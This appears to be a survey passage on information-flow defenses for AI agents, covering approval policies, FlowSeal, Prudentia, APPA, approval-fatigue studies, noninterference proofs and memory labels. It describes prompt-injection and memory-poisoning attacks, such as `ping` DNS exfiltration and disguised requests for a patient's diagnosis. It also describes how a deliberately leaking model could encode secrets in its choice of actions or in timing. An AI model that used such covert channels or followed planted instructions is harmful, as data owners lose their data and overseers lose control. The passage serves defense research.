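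| Priya's sales preview, after the agent has read Vera's email | untrusted | Alex, Priya | Marco | ask |

In the third case, Alex may have asked for the post, or Vera's email may have contained an instruction to make it. The software can't determine which, so it requests human approval.

The system shows Marco the figures in the first message without asking the user, even if the agent included them by mistake. A developer can catch such mistakes by removing the exception for trusted contexts, but the system then asks the user about every message that would reach a new reader.

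### Who may authorize a release

Under the Teams policy, the approval request goes to Alex, even though the preview came from Priya. Zhou and Zhang point out that someone may have access to a document without the authority to pass it on. Under Myers and Liskov's labels, only the owner of a restriction could relax it, so the request would go to Priya. Asking Alex is defensible in an office where Alex could forward the preview by hand, since the agent then gets no more power than its user. It is harder to defend when the document is someone else's medical record.

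An organization can also decide some cases in advance. In one of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a workflow allows an agent to follow a manager's task list within a fixed set of actions, which amounts to a standing endorsement. Such a rule avoids the fatigue of human reviewers, but any mistake in it affects every case it covers. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, required approval for many shell commands that could send data to unknown sites but made an exception for `ping`. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack that exploited this exception, in which instructions hidden in a code file made the agent read secrets such as API keys and send them out through the domain name lookup that `ping` performs.

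An approval has to cover exactly what the agent then does, whoever gives it. In Zhou and Zhang's hypothetical example, a user approves sending one summary to Alice. The software turns this approval into a credential for sending mail, so the mail service also accepts a message to Bob. Kravchenko and colleagues' system, APPA, ties each approval to one call with its exact arguments, and the approval expires once the call has run. The approval may come from a rule, a person or a model, each with a written mandate that limits what it may approve. This precision is worthwhile because nobody can take back a release. Revoking access stops future reads but doesn't remove what the recipient already has.

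Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that approves the agent's actions in place of the user. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations, so instructions planted in a file don't reach it directly and the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. In tests, the model blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary calls. It missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted.

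In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as consent. For example, it counted a user's request to clean up a pull request as permission to overwrite the branch's history. This is a serious weakness in a model that authorizes releases, because the decision depends on whether the right person agreed to the specific action. Anthropic has since put sending code or secrets to outsiders in a category that the checker is designed never to approve. Users who want such an action have to run it themselves or leave auto mode.

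### FlowSeal

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (September 2026) presents FlowSeal, a system that combines fixed rules, a checking model and the data's owner. It protects sensitive records held by an assistant from outsiders who try to get them. In the paper's main example, Jane's agent holds Mark's mental health diagnosis, and Mark's ex-wife Emily wants to learn it.

An earlier defense instructs the agent to verify the sender and get Mark's consent whenever someone requests information. Emily can get around these instructions by disguising her request. In one attack, she shares a page of notes and invites Jane to fill in her part. In another, she lists true and false statements about Mark and asks Jane to delete the false ones, leaving only the true ones. In a third, she asks by email only for the reply "completed" and requests the details on a separate shared page.

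FlowSeal doesn't rely on the agent to recognize these situations. It works as follows:

1. Before the agent starts, the data's owner or an automatic import registers each sensitive record with its owner and permitted recipients.
2. Code outside the model keeps track of which records the agent has read.
3. Before each write or share, the code checks the recipient. It always allows recipients whom the owner has marked as trusted and always refuses those on a blocklist.
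4. For any other recipient, a separate model compares the proposed text with the records the agent has read. It answers only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED", because an explanation could reveal something about the records.
5. If the answer is "BLOCKED", the agent can ask the owner for consent to share particular records. If the owner agrees, the recipient becomes trusted for those records.

The paper calls step 4 declassification, but a correct "SAFE" only loosens a label that was too strict for that message, without releasing anything secret. Protected data goes to a new reader only after the owner consents in step 5.

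The table shows the share of sensitive items that leaked in the three attacks.

| Attack | Earlier defense based on instructions | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in a shared page | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Deleting false statements | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Splitting the request across two channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

FlowSeal's leak rate was between 0 and 3.3 percent across all the attacks tested, and it completed 72.4 percent of harmless tasks. The best of five prompt-based defenses completed 75.9 percent, but leaked 54.7 percent of the items in the attack that used false statements. In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, that attack extracted 34.7 percent of the items from an agent with another defense and none from an agent with FlowSeal.

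FlowSeal is much better at withholding data than at releasing it when it should. The harmless tasks didn't require any sensitive information, but in a separate test the requests were legitimate and the owner was ready to consent. Only 32.7 percent of the items reached the recipient under FlowSeal, compared with 61.0 to 85.6 percent under four of the other defenses, partly because the agent asked for consent less often.

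Its protection and usefulness both depend heavily on the checking model. When the checker always returned "SAFE", the leak rate in the shared-page attack rose from 0.5 to 24.9 percent. When it always returned "BLOCKED", the agent completed none of the harmless tasks. The checker is weakest against paraphrase, and an attacker might also split one fact across several messages that each look harmless.

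The paper excludes prompt injection from its threat model, which leaves another gap. The checker doesn't see the conversation, but it reads the proposed message, so an attacker who can dictate part of that message could include instructions to the checker.

### Prudentia

Each question takes up someone's time, and ordinary benchmark scores don't count this cost. They usually compare an agent that obeys its policy without any help with an unprotected agent that does whatever it likes. In practice, many unprotected agents have to ask a person before every consequential action. Kolluri and colleagues therefore count the approvals. For a run τ, let v(τ) be the number of calls that need one. With n tasks, they define:

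TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with v(τ) ≤ k) / n

TCR is the task completion rate. At k = 0, the agent gets no help, and at k = ∞, a person approves everything it requests. The second measure is the total number of approvals over all completed tasks.

On AgentDojo with o3-mini, a basic agent that asked before every consequential action needed an average of 48.2 approvals per run of the benchmark. Label checks reduced this to 32.4 because the agent no longer had to ask about calls that satisfied the policy. Fides needed 18.8 and Prudentia about 17. The gap between them was larger with o4-mini, where Fides needed 36.8 approvals and Prudentia 19.2. Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2 compared with 75.7 percent.

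Besides planning around the policies, Prudentia can choose how to handle a hidden text it has to read. It can ask the user to endorse the text, or it can open the text without asking and accept an untrusted context. Suppose an email from outside the company contains ten jobs, each of which requires a consequential action. If the user endorses the email, the agent can do all ten jobs after that one approval instead of asking for ten. But if the agent only has to report the email's contents to the user, it can open the email without asking. On tasks that depend on untrusted data, Prudentia needed up to 2.5 times fewer approvals than Fides.

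An endorsement also permits more than an approval. Once the user has endorsed the email, the software treats all of it as trusted, including an eleventh instruction that the user overlooked. Separate approvals would let the user stop the eleventh action, if the user is still reading the requests by then. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to let users declassify whole documents in a similar way. Whether private data may be sent out depends heavily on the situation, so the user has to approve the particular call.

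No people took part in these experiments. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would approve the legitimate calls and stop the malicious ones, so the results measure how often the agent would request approval but don't test how well people would judge the calls.

### APPA

APPA, released in July 2026, does more than refuse a call. Reading more data can't loosen the context label, so APPA searches for other steps that would make the call possible and gives the agent a list of them:

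- It can complete a missing earlier step, such as a required review.
- It can get a one-time approval for this exact call.
- It can run a registered program that removes the sensitive parts of the data.
- If the problem is that reading something would restrict the context, it can do the reading in a separate branch.

The branch is a child agent that starts with a copy of the conversation so far and the same context label. If it started with a clean label, the agent could use branches to strip the restrictions from secrets it had already read. Whatever the child reads tightens only the child's label. For example, a support agent might have a child read a public issue tracker and return only a ticket number, a severity and a component name. Code checks the format of the answer and discards the child's transcript, so the parent never reads what strangers wrote in the tracker.

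An attacker can still make the child report a false severity, as with short answers from a quarantined model. The company therefore has to decide in advance whether the parent may rely on such answers, and allowing it to do so is another standing endorsement. Abandoning a branch also doesn't undo its side effects, such as an email the child has already sent.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models on 20 multistep office scenarios of their own. It completed 88 to 90 percent of the runs, and no attack succeeded in 600 runs. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, removing the list of possible next steps reduced completion from 88 to 35.0 percent, and removing branches reduced it to 56.5 percent. No attack succeeded in either case, so the two features affected task completion rather than resistance to attacks. On an outside benchmark of 24 tasks, APPA completed 64.2 to 76.7 percent, and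 no attack succeeded.

Two setups based on Fides completed only 36 to 46 percent of the office runs, and attacks succeeded in 26 to 35 percent. Kravchenko and colleagues configured these setups themselves, without several of the rules that the scenarios test, such as which step must come first, so the comparison is weak evidence about Fides as a method.

### Approval fatigue

Both systems try to spare users unnecessary questions. A common argument for this is approval fatigue, the idea that people who get too many requests stop reading them. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most of the commands are probably harmless. The same users also reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, so they don't simply accept everything.

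A controlled study in the same article gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, who knew only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's checking model blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

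In this study, Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. Part of the decline in refusals may also be because people who approve requests without reading them get through 50 sooner. Still, the refusal rate was already low early in the session, at 17 percent, so fatigue can't be the only problem.

Many people turn off approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agent incidents and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the request didn't show what the action would do. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. An approval is also weak evidence of what a user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that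 repeated approval may come from habit or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A system that learns from past approvals could therefore learn to permit actions that nobody carefully considered.

None of this shows that people decide better when they get fewer requests. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested three ways of handling permissions with 113 people from outside the software industry. Participants supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The first group decided on every action. In the second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the participant. The third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask"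 or "never" for each.

| Group | Average number of requests | Share of requests for excessive actions that participants approved |
|---|---|---|
| Decided on every action | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| Model allowed some actions | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| Set rules in advance | 10.9 | 66.8% |

The group that set rules blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than the group that decided on everything. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the excessive actions when asked. This group's approval rates aren't directly comparable with the others, because its members got requests only where they had chosen "ask". Yan also added people to this group after random assignment had ended.

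The first two groups are easier to compare, since everyone in them had to approve or reject the same seven excessive actions. The people who saw fewer requests approved slightly more of these actions, which is some evidence against the idea that cutting requests from 18 to 10 makes people more careful. But a session of about 11 minutes may be too short for fatigue to develop, so the result may not hold over a working day.

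Better evidence supports improving what each approval request shows. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains the full rows.

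They showed such requests to 80 volunteers in four formats. Each person made 12 decisions, and half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
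| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

For the invoices, the summary stated that the attachment came from the raw rows and would go to the auditor. After adjustment, the summary did 7.9 percentage points better than the log, but this advantage is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts at all. Label tracking can supply some of these facts automatically, as when Microsoft's policy lists the people who would gain access to a message. But people in this study expected trouble, and a user who sees one attack in a thousand requests would not.

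A developer therefore has to choose between asking a person and blocking the action. Label checks can remove many harmless requests, but if the policy is to ask, a real attack still leads to an approval request, and even with the best format, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Hossain and colleagues also tested blocking without a person. In 120 attack runs with each of two small models, blocking reduced the number of unsafe actions from 52 to 6 with one model and from 58 to 7 with the other. The number of harmless runs completed, also out of 120, fell only from 104 to 100 and from 110 to 106. However, when the software had only partial records of what the agent had done, blocking every uncertain case meant that agents completed only 76.7 percent of harmless tasks. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending those cases to a person, with a note of what evidence is missing.

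## What the guarantees prove and what they assume

A developer who lets software allow or block actions without asking a person needs to know what the software's checks guarantee. A benchmark can't show this, because a better attack may succeed where the benchmark's attacks failed. A proof can cover every attack that fits its definitions, including attacks nobody has invented yet, but its assumptions may not hold in a real system.

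### Noninterference and explicit secrecy

The two relevant definitions of secrecy both compare runs that start from different secrets. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of all the data that an agent's tools can reach. d₁ ≈ d₂ means that they agree on everything public. For example, they might differ only in the figures in Priya's sales preview, so an outsider who sees only public data can't tell them apart.

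Noninterference requires that the outsider still can't tell them apart after the program has run. If P(d) is the data that program P leaves behind when it starts from d, then

if d₁ ≈ d₂, then P(d₁) ≈ P(d₂)

Barthe (2026), in *Formalization of Security*, traces this definition to Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer, and points out that it concerns sets of runs, not single runs. An auditor therefore can't tell from the log of one run whether the program satisfies it, because that also depends on what the program would have done with a different secret.

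In 2016, Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, in *Explicit Secrecy*, proposed a weaker definition to pin down what taint tracking achieves, and showed that the core algorithms of several popular taint trackers satisfy it. Explicit secrecy keeps the sequence of steps fixed. Suppose a program carries out certain steps when it starts from d₁, and let g(d) be the result of carrying out those same steps on data d. Explicit secrecy requires, for every such sequence, that

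if d₁ ≈ d₂, then g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂)

It doesn't matter whether the program would really have taken those steps when starting from d₂.

A textbook example shows the difference. Let s be a secret that is 0 or 1, and let x be a public variable.

- The program `x = s` copies the secret. Its one step gives x = 1 if s is 1 and x = 0 if s is 0, so it violates both definitions.
- The program `if s == 1 then x = 1 else x = 0` never copies anything. If s is 1, its one step is "set x to 1", which gives x = 1 whatever the secret is. The other branch always gives x = 0. The program therefore satisfies explicit secrecy, although x ends up equal to s every time. It violates noninterference.

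The copy is an explicit flow, and the leak through the choice of branch is an implicit flow. An agent can also leak through an implicit flow. Suppose Alex's agent posts a public lunch invitation when sales have risen and posts nothing when they have fallen. The invitation contains no figures, but anyone who knows this pattern learns which way sales went.

### Why Fides settles for explicit secrecy

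Once an agent has read Priya's preview, any later decision it makes may depend on the figures. To guarantee noninterference, Costa and colleagues would have had to stop the agent from using almost any tool that may write public data after it had used one that may read secret data, even if it only wanted to publish an agenda that was already public. They considered this too restrictive and chose explicit secrecy for Fides, as the designers of TaintDroid and several browser defenses had done.

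The resulting leak can be larger than one bit. Suppose Fides has stored 16 public web pages in variables and then opens Priya's preview. It is still allowed to post any of those pages publicly, because each stored page keeps its own label. The choice among 16 pages can reveal up to 4 bits about the preview, and eight posts can reveal up to 32 bits, which is enough for a sales figure. If the policy also requires a trusted context for every post, a stranger's text can't direct the choice of pages, but the model could still leak the preview this way by itself.

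The formal definition in the Fides paper is also weaker than the paper's label check. It treats the conversation history as part of the program g, not the data d. If the model reads a secret and retypes it in an email, the retyped text becomes a fixed part of g, and the definition does not count this as a leak. The loop still blocks the email, because everything the model writes takes the context label. The definition also assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same input, although real models usually choose their words partly at random.

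### LLMbda

Garby and colleagues proved noninterference for agents by designing a programming language, LLMbda, in which it holds for every program. LLMbda extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language built from functions. Each value carries a label, and each operation passes labels on to its result. The conversation with the model also has a label, the join of the labels of all messages sent so far.

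A program can manage this conversation with two commands. `fork` runs part of the program in a temporary copy of the conversation and then restores the original. `clear` empties both the conversation and its label. A programmer can build a quarantined model by forking the conversation, clearing the copy, asking about a stranger's email there, and returning the answer with the label "untrusted". The email never enters the original conversation, so that conversation's label doesn't change. The quarantined model is a fixed part of Fides's design, whereas an LLMbda program can decide case by case what to isolate.

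To catch implicit flows, the interpreter also keeps a label for the program's current position, which reflects everything that influenced the decision to get there. Inside a branch that depends on a secret, this label is "secret". If that branch tries to add a message to a public conversation, the interpreter stops the program. Changing the conversation's label to "secret" inside the branch wouldn't be enough, because the label would change only in runs that take the branch. In other runs the conversation would stay public, and the missing message would reveal that the program had not taken the branch. A programmer can avoid the stop by labeling the conversation "secret" before the branch.

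Such details are easy to miss, and Garby and colleagues found flows that the tracking in CaMeL, the earlier dual-model system, doesn't cover.

The theorem has to allow for randomness and for programs that never finish. From each starting point, every result an outsider might see has some probability. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the program doesn't finish, which includes runs that the interpreter stops. Two starting points that differ only in secrets pass the test if an outsider could attribute the whole difference in these probabilities to unfinished runs. This is the case when the larger of the two probabilities for each result, added up over all results, comes to at most 1.

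| Starting point | Answers "yes" | Answers "no" | Doesn't finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales rose | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Sales fell | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The larger values, 0.6 and 0.3, add up to 0.9, so the program passes. If it instead answered "no" with probability 0.8 when sales fell, the sum would be at least 1.3, and the program would fail. If every run finishes, the two rows must be identical for the program to pass. If some runs don't finish, the statistical distance between the rows (half the sum of the differences in the "yes" and "no" columns) can't exceed the average probability of not finishing, which is 0.2 here.

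The proof uses an altered version of the program that skips any computation once its label is too secret for the outsider. This version behaves the same for both secrets because it never uses them, and it produces each visible result at least as often as the original does. Its probabilities are therefore upper limits on the original's probabilities under either secret, and they add up to at most 1.

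Garby and colleagues checked the proof in Lean. It covers all LLMbda programs, including code that a model writes during a run, and the theorems apply directly to the interpreter that runs the agents. GIF's Lean proof covers only small changes around one fixed prompt. Researchers had used computers to check noninterference proofs before, as Barthe describes for the seL4 operating system kernel, but not for a program that calls a language model.

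An outsider may still learn something by noticing that a run has stopped with an error, and these leaks can add up if other software keeps restarting the agent. The theorem treats tools as functions inside the program rather than as live outside services. It also assumes that each answer from the model depends only on the conversation the program sends. If the company hosting the model kept a memory across conversations, a secret from a cleared fork could appear in a public answer.

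### What happens when a program endorses data

LLMbda programs can endorse untrusted data. For example, an agent may use a quarantined model to sort a stranger's email into one of a few fixed categories, then endorse the category and make it the subject of a reply. This deliberately weakens the integrity guarantee, since the stranger has some influence over a trusted field.

A second theorem shows that noninterference still holds for secrets, as seen by an observer who ignores integrity labels, whatever the attacker writes and whatever the program endorses. This rules out a flaw that a badly designed endorsement command could have, where it removes the label "secret" along with "untrusted" and lets an attacker get secrets out. The same proof covers the reverse case, a command that declassifies data without affecting its integrity.

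To test the language, Garby and colleagues wrote an agent called Randori and ran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The model first writes a program for the whole task and tries it out on an artificial version of the bank account, where it can fix mistakes without real data affecting the plan. The program may contain endorsements, but the model must choose them before it reads anything untrusted.

The table shows the share of runs that completed the task without an attack.

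| Agent | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | 75.0% | 75.0% | 64.6% |
| Randori without endorsement | not tested | 62.5% | 54.2% |
| CaMeL without policy checks | 66.7% | not tested | 70.8% |
| CaMeL with policy checks | 37.5% | not tested | 37.5% |

Randori did about as well as CaMeL without checks and much better than CaMeL with checks, with margins of error of about 19 to 27 percentage points. Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its advantage comes from the language.

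Attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. In 873 of these runs, writing the program in advance was enough to defeat the attack, so 2 of the remaining 423 is the more informative figure. Both successes involved the same task, in which the user asks the agent to make a payment described in a file and the attacker has replaced the file's contents. The program endorsed the file, as the task seemed to require, and paid the attacker. Without endorsement, no attack succeeded, but the agent can't do tasks of this kind. The theorem holds in either case, because it doesn't guarantee that endorsed data is trustworthy.

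### Putting the policy into types

Two other projects use existing programming languages whose compilers restrict what a program may do. *Language-Based Agent Control* uses Haskell, whose types describe both what a piece of code returns and what effects it may have. For example, code of type `Int` can only compute a whole number, and the compiler rejects it if it tries to open a file.

The system, ELBA, has the model answer each request with a Haskell program of a type the developer chooses. If the program doesn't have that type, ELBA returns the compiler's error to the model, which tries again. The program may call further agents, but only under the same or stricter restrictions.

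ELBA controls information flow with labelled computations from LIO, an established Haskell library. Each computation keeps a current label, which works like a context label, and LIO checks it against the destination whenever the program writes. The program can also run a subagent separately and receive its result as a sealed value, which leaves the main label unchanged. Unlike a quarantined model, the subagent can keep its tools, because LIO restricts them once the subagent has read untrusted text.

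The soundness theorem in *Language-Based Agent Control* covers any property that the language's type system guarantees for every program it accepts. Such a property still holds when a model writes parts of the program, provided each part passes the type check before it runs. The proof replaces each call to an agent with an ordinary function that fetches the model's code, checks it and evaluates it. The theorem therefore adds no secrecy guarantee of its own, so ELBA's protection is only as strong as that of the library it is built on.

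In one worst-case test, the researchers made every subagent that received a planted text treat it as its only instructions. They ran 735 attacks on AgentDojo's Slack tasks with each of four models. No attack succeeded with the policies on, compared with between 114 and 310 per model with them off. The policies also reduced task completion under attack from between 67 and 76 percent to between 40 and 48 percent. Without attacks, ELBA completed 8 to 10 of the 21 Slack tasks under its policies, compared with 4 to 6 for CaMeL, but it took about three times as long.

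### The "Classified" type

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses Scala 3, whose compiler can record in a function's type which capabilities the function holds. A capability is a value that grants access to something, such as a file or the network. A function with no capabilities is pure, which means it can compute a result but can't write, send or print anything.

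Their system, TACIT, gives the agent secret text only inside a wrapper of type `Classified`. The agent can't open the wrapper. It can pass a function to the wrapper's `map` method, which applies the function to the text and puts the result in a new wrapper. The method accepts only pure functions:

- `secret.map(s => s.toUpperCase)` compiles, and its result stays wrapped.
- `secret.map(s => { file.write(s); s })` doesn't compile, because the function holds a capability to write to a file.

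The wrapper stops the one-bit leak too. A pure function can test whether the preview mentions falling sales, but the result, "true" or "false", stays wrapped. Code outside the wrapper can't use it to decide whether to post a lunch invitation, and the function itself can't post anything because it is pure. If the agent prints the result, it receives only `Classified(****)`, while the user's terminal shows the contents.

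For tasks that need a language model, such as summarizing, TACIT sends the text to a separate trusted model and wraps the reply. The drawback is that the agent can't base its next action on what a secret document contains.

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a software project with a folder of secrets, in 131 trials per model. An attacker had planted instructions in 120 of the trials, and in the other 11 the user asked for the secrets outright or posed as someone entitled to them. When the files were wrapped, no secret reached the agent's output, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 still completed 99.2 and 90.0 percent of the ordinary tasks, respectively. Without the wrapper, Claude leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax in 11.

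Writing Scala didn't seem to hurt the models' performance. On τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. On SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of software repairs, MiniMax M2.5's score fell from 43.3 to 41.7 percent.

### What checking before the run adds

A runtime check covers only the branches that the program takes. A compiler examines all of them, which matters for implicit flows because a program can leak information by not taking an action. The compiler also checks the program before it runs, whereas a runtime check may fail after the program has already sent the first of two emails.

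Refusals can also leak information. If a program stops at a point it reaches only when sales have fallen, anyone who sees it stop can infer that sales fell. The compiler accepts or refuses a program based on its text, so a refusal reveals nothing about a secret that the model hadn't read when it wrote the program.

A compiler can't check every label, because some become known only when the program runs. For example, a program's text doesn't show who received an email that the program will fetch. ELBA's compiler therefore ensures only that the program uses LIO's operations, and LIO compares the labels at runtime. TACIT likewise checks at runtime whether a file is inside a permitted folder.

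The extra step takes little time. On τ²-bench, between 0.3 and 7.9 percent of TACIT's programs needed another attempt to compile. In ELBA, 0.26 percent of benchmark runs failed because the model never produced a program that compiled.

### The assumptions

These guarantees depend on conditions that the proofs take for granted.

1. The labels are correct. A secret labelled "public" can go anywhere, and a stranger's text labelled "trusted" can trigger payments. Costa and colleagues mention a system that might upgrade a document to "trusted" after an injection detector has passed it. The integrity guarantee would then be no better than the detector.

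2. The tools are honest. Fides relies on a declaration of what each tool reads and writes. If a translation tool secretly sends its input to its maker, the policy doesn't count the call as a release, and the data leaves with every check passed. Malicious instructions in a tool description also get through, because Fides trusts those descriptions.

3. Every way out has a check. LLMbda tracks labels everywhere, but a developer still has to put a check in front of each sensitive tool. TACIT's compiler can't look inside outside programs that the agent starts, so for those the protection shrinks to a list of allowed commands. Some systems have a separate, detailed policy for each tool. *SPA* (2026) notes that such policies can express more than a comparison of labels, but the guarantee then depends on each one being correct and complete.

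4. The user's request is trustworthy. If Alex pastes a stranger's text into the request, the agent treats its instructions as Alex's own, and the consequential-action rule lets them through. The confidentiality rule still protects labelled secrets, unless the policy makes an exception for trusted contexts. With that exception, the stranger's text can also direct a leak.

5. Nobody learns anything from timing. Costa and colleagues exclude timing and the length of network packets from their model. If an agent pauses longer before a public request when sales have fallen, an observer can learn this although every label is right. Barthe describes how cryptographers deal with such leaks. They add the observable side effects to the model of the program, such as which memory addresses it uses, and prove that these don't depend on the secret. Nothing comparable covers a language model that chooses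 how many steps to take.

### Attackers, mistakes and models that try to leak

An agent may do harm because an outsider has manipulated it, because the model has made a mistake, or because the model itself is trying to send data out. The table shows which protections apply in each case if the assumptions hold.

| Protection | Outside attacker | Model's mistake | Model that tries to leak |
|---|---|---|---|
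| Consequential-action rule | blocks harmful actions once untrusted text is in the context | none in a trusted context | none in a trusted context |
| Confidentiality rule at every exit | blocks copies of secrets, but not leaks through the choice of actions | blocks accidental copies | blocks copies, but not leaks through the choice of actions |
| Noninterference in LLMbda | blocks both kinds of leak, except through unfinished runs and timing | the same | the same |
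| `Classified` wrapper | blocks both kinds of leak, except through unfinished runs and timing | the same | the same, and the main model never receives the secret |

All of these protections work against an outside attacker even if the model obeys every planted instruction. Their weak point is data that someone has endorsed, as in the two Randori payments.

Explicit secrecy is probably enough to prevent accidental leaks, as long as the confidentiality rule also applies in trusted contexts, because a confused model is unlikely to encode a sales figure in its choice of web pages. Types can prevent some other mistakes. In a test from *Language-Based Agent Control*, agents compiled bibliographies, and the type system accepted only entries that came directly from a publication database. None of the 925 citations had a wrong author, year or identifier, while an ordinary agent with web search got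 19 of 1,002 wrong. Labels and types would not stop an agent from choosing an irrelevant paper, though.

The hardest case is a model that deliberately leaks data. Costa and colleagues count the model among the trusted parts of the system. Labels record only where text came from, so they don't capture the model's intent. If the model has read only trusted text, its output is also labeled trusted, and the consequential-action rule lets it delete files or pay anyone. A policy with an exception for trusted contexts would also let it mail Priya's figures to a competitor. Without that exception, the model can't copy the figures out, but it can still encode them in its actions. It can do this more easily than an attacker who has to plan everything in an email, because it sees the whole context and can adapt as it goes.

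LLMbda's secrecy theorem makes no assumption about the model's intentions, so it holds even if the model is hostile. The integrity guarantee is weaker, because a hostile model could write a program that endorses everything it reads. Garby and colleagues suggest that the surrounding software could restrict such endorsements. They leave a fuller method, such as analysing each program before it runs, to future work.

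Odersky and colleagues designed TACIT for a main model that may be actively malicious. If such a model runs on another company's servers, putting a secret in its context sends the secret out, whatever the tools do afterward. Fides assumes that no adversary can observe exchanges with the model. TACIT keeps secrets out of those exchanges, but the model could still extract them more slowly. For example, it could submit a pure function that takes longer to run if the secret text contains a certain word, and the delay would reveal one bit.

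## Labels across tasks, memory and several agents

AgentDojo resets the agent after every task, and most of the systems described so far track labels only until the task ends. An assistant in real use keeps notes, files and a memory of earlier conversations, and may hand work to other agents. When a session ends, the software discards the context and its label, and the next session starts at "trusted, public". If the agent then loads a saved note that has no label of its own, the software treats any secret in it as public and any text from a stranger as trusted.

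In an example from *Ghost in the Agent*, an agent saves a confidential forecast of a project's revenue. Three days later, the user asks for an operations report, and the agent retrieves the forecast and uses it in the report. NeuroTaint can follow this flow because it saves its labels at the end of one session and reloads them in the next. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* warns that leaks between sessions become the default without mandatory labels on everything an agent writes to memory or retrieves from it.

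### Labels on memories

Saving a label is easy when a tool copies a file unchanged. It is harder for memories because the model usually rewrites what it saves. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes how an attacker can exploit this. The attacker places the parts of an instruction in sources the agent will read, and the agent summarizes them and saves the summary as its own note. Many sessions later, an unrelated request retrieves the note, and the agent follows the instruction. A digital signature on the note would correctly show that the agent wrote it, but not that the instruction came from the attacker.

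The cautious remedy is to join labels in memory too. In *ClawMMU* (2026), a memory system for agents, a new memory gets the lowest level of authority among its inputs, and the agent may use it only where it may use all of those inputs. This causes label creep in memory. A daily summary that draws on a single email from a stranger stays untrusted, and so does everything the agent later derives from it.

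MemLineage tries to avoid this by estimating how strongly each retrieved entry influenced the new one and passing on the label "untrusted" only when the estimate is above a threshold. Ouyang and Hou simulated a chain of summaries in which the estimate falls at each step, from 0.9 at the first link to 0.22 at the fifth. A threshold of 0.3 works for the first link but loses the label at the fifth, so they put the safe limit for such a chain at 0.1. A wrong estimate does more damage in memory than in a single tool call, because the store keeps the mislabeled note and later sessions build on it.

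If a person needs to act on an untrusted memory, they can endorse it. *PerMIT* (2026) displays the untrusted text for confirmation and, if it is confirmed, saves exactly that text as a new trusted copy. It never changes the label of a stored memory, so an auditor can find every endorsement, but the protection depends on whoever confirms the text.

### An invoice stored on Monday and paid on Tuesday

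*SPA*, published in August 2026, uses the example of a user who asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice from a company called Acme and keep the details. An attacker has put their own account number in the invoice, along with an instruction to the agent. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice.

If the agent loads the stored text into the planner's context, the planted instruction can change what the planner does. If the software hides the text, the planner does what the user asked, but the money still goes to the attacker unless a policy also checks the label on the account number.

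SPA splits Monday's result into three records: the invoice itself, its label, and a description of what it is. The planner wrote the description before any tool ran, so it contains nothing from the invoice. On Tuesday, the planner receives only the description, which is enough to find the right record. It then writes a plan:

1. Retrieve the stored invoice, which comes back with Monday's label, "untrusted".
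2. Ask a quarantined model for the account number and the amount. The answer is also untrusted.
3. Send the money. The payment tool accepts only trusted input, so SPA rejects the plan.

SPA rejects the plan before step 1 has run. The user gets a failure message and has to pay the bill some other way.

### One complete plan per request

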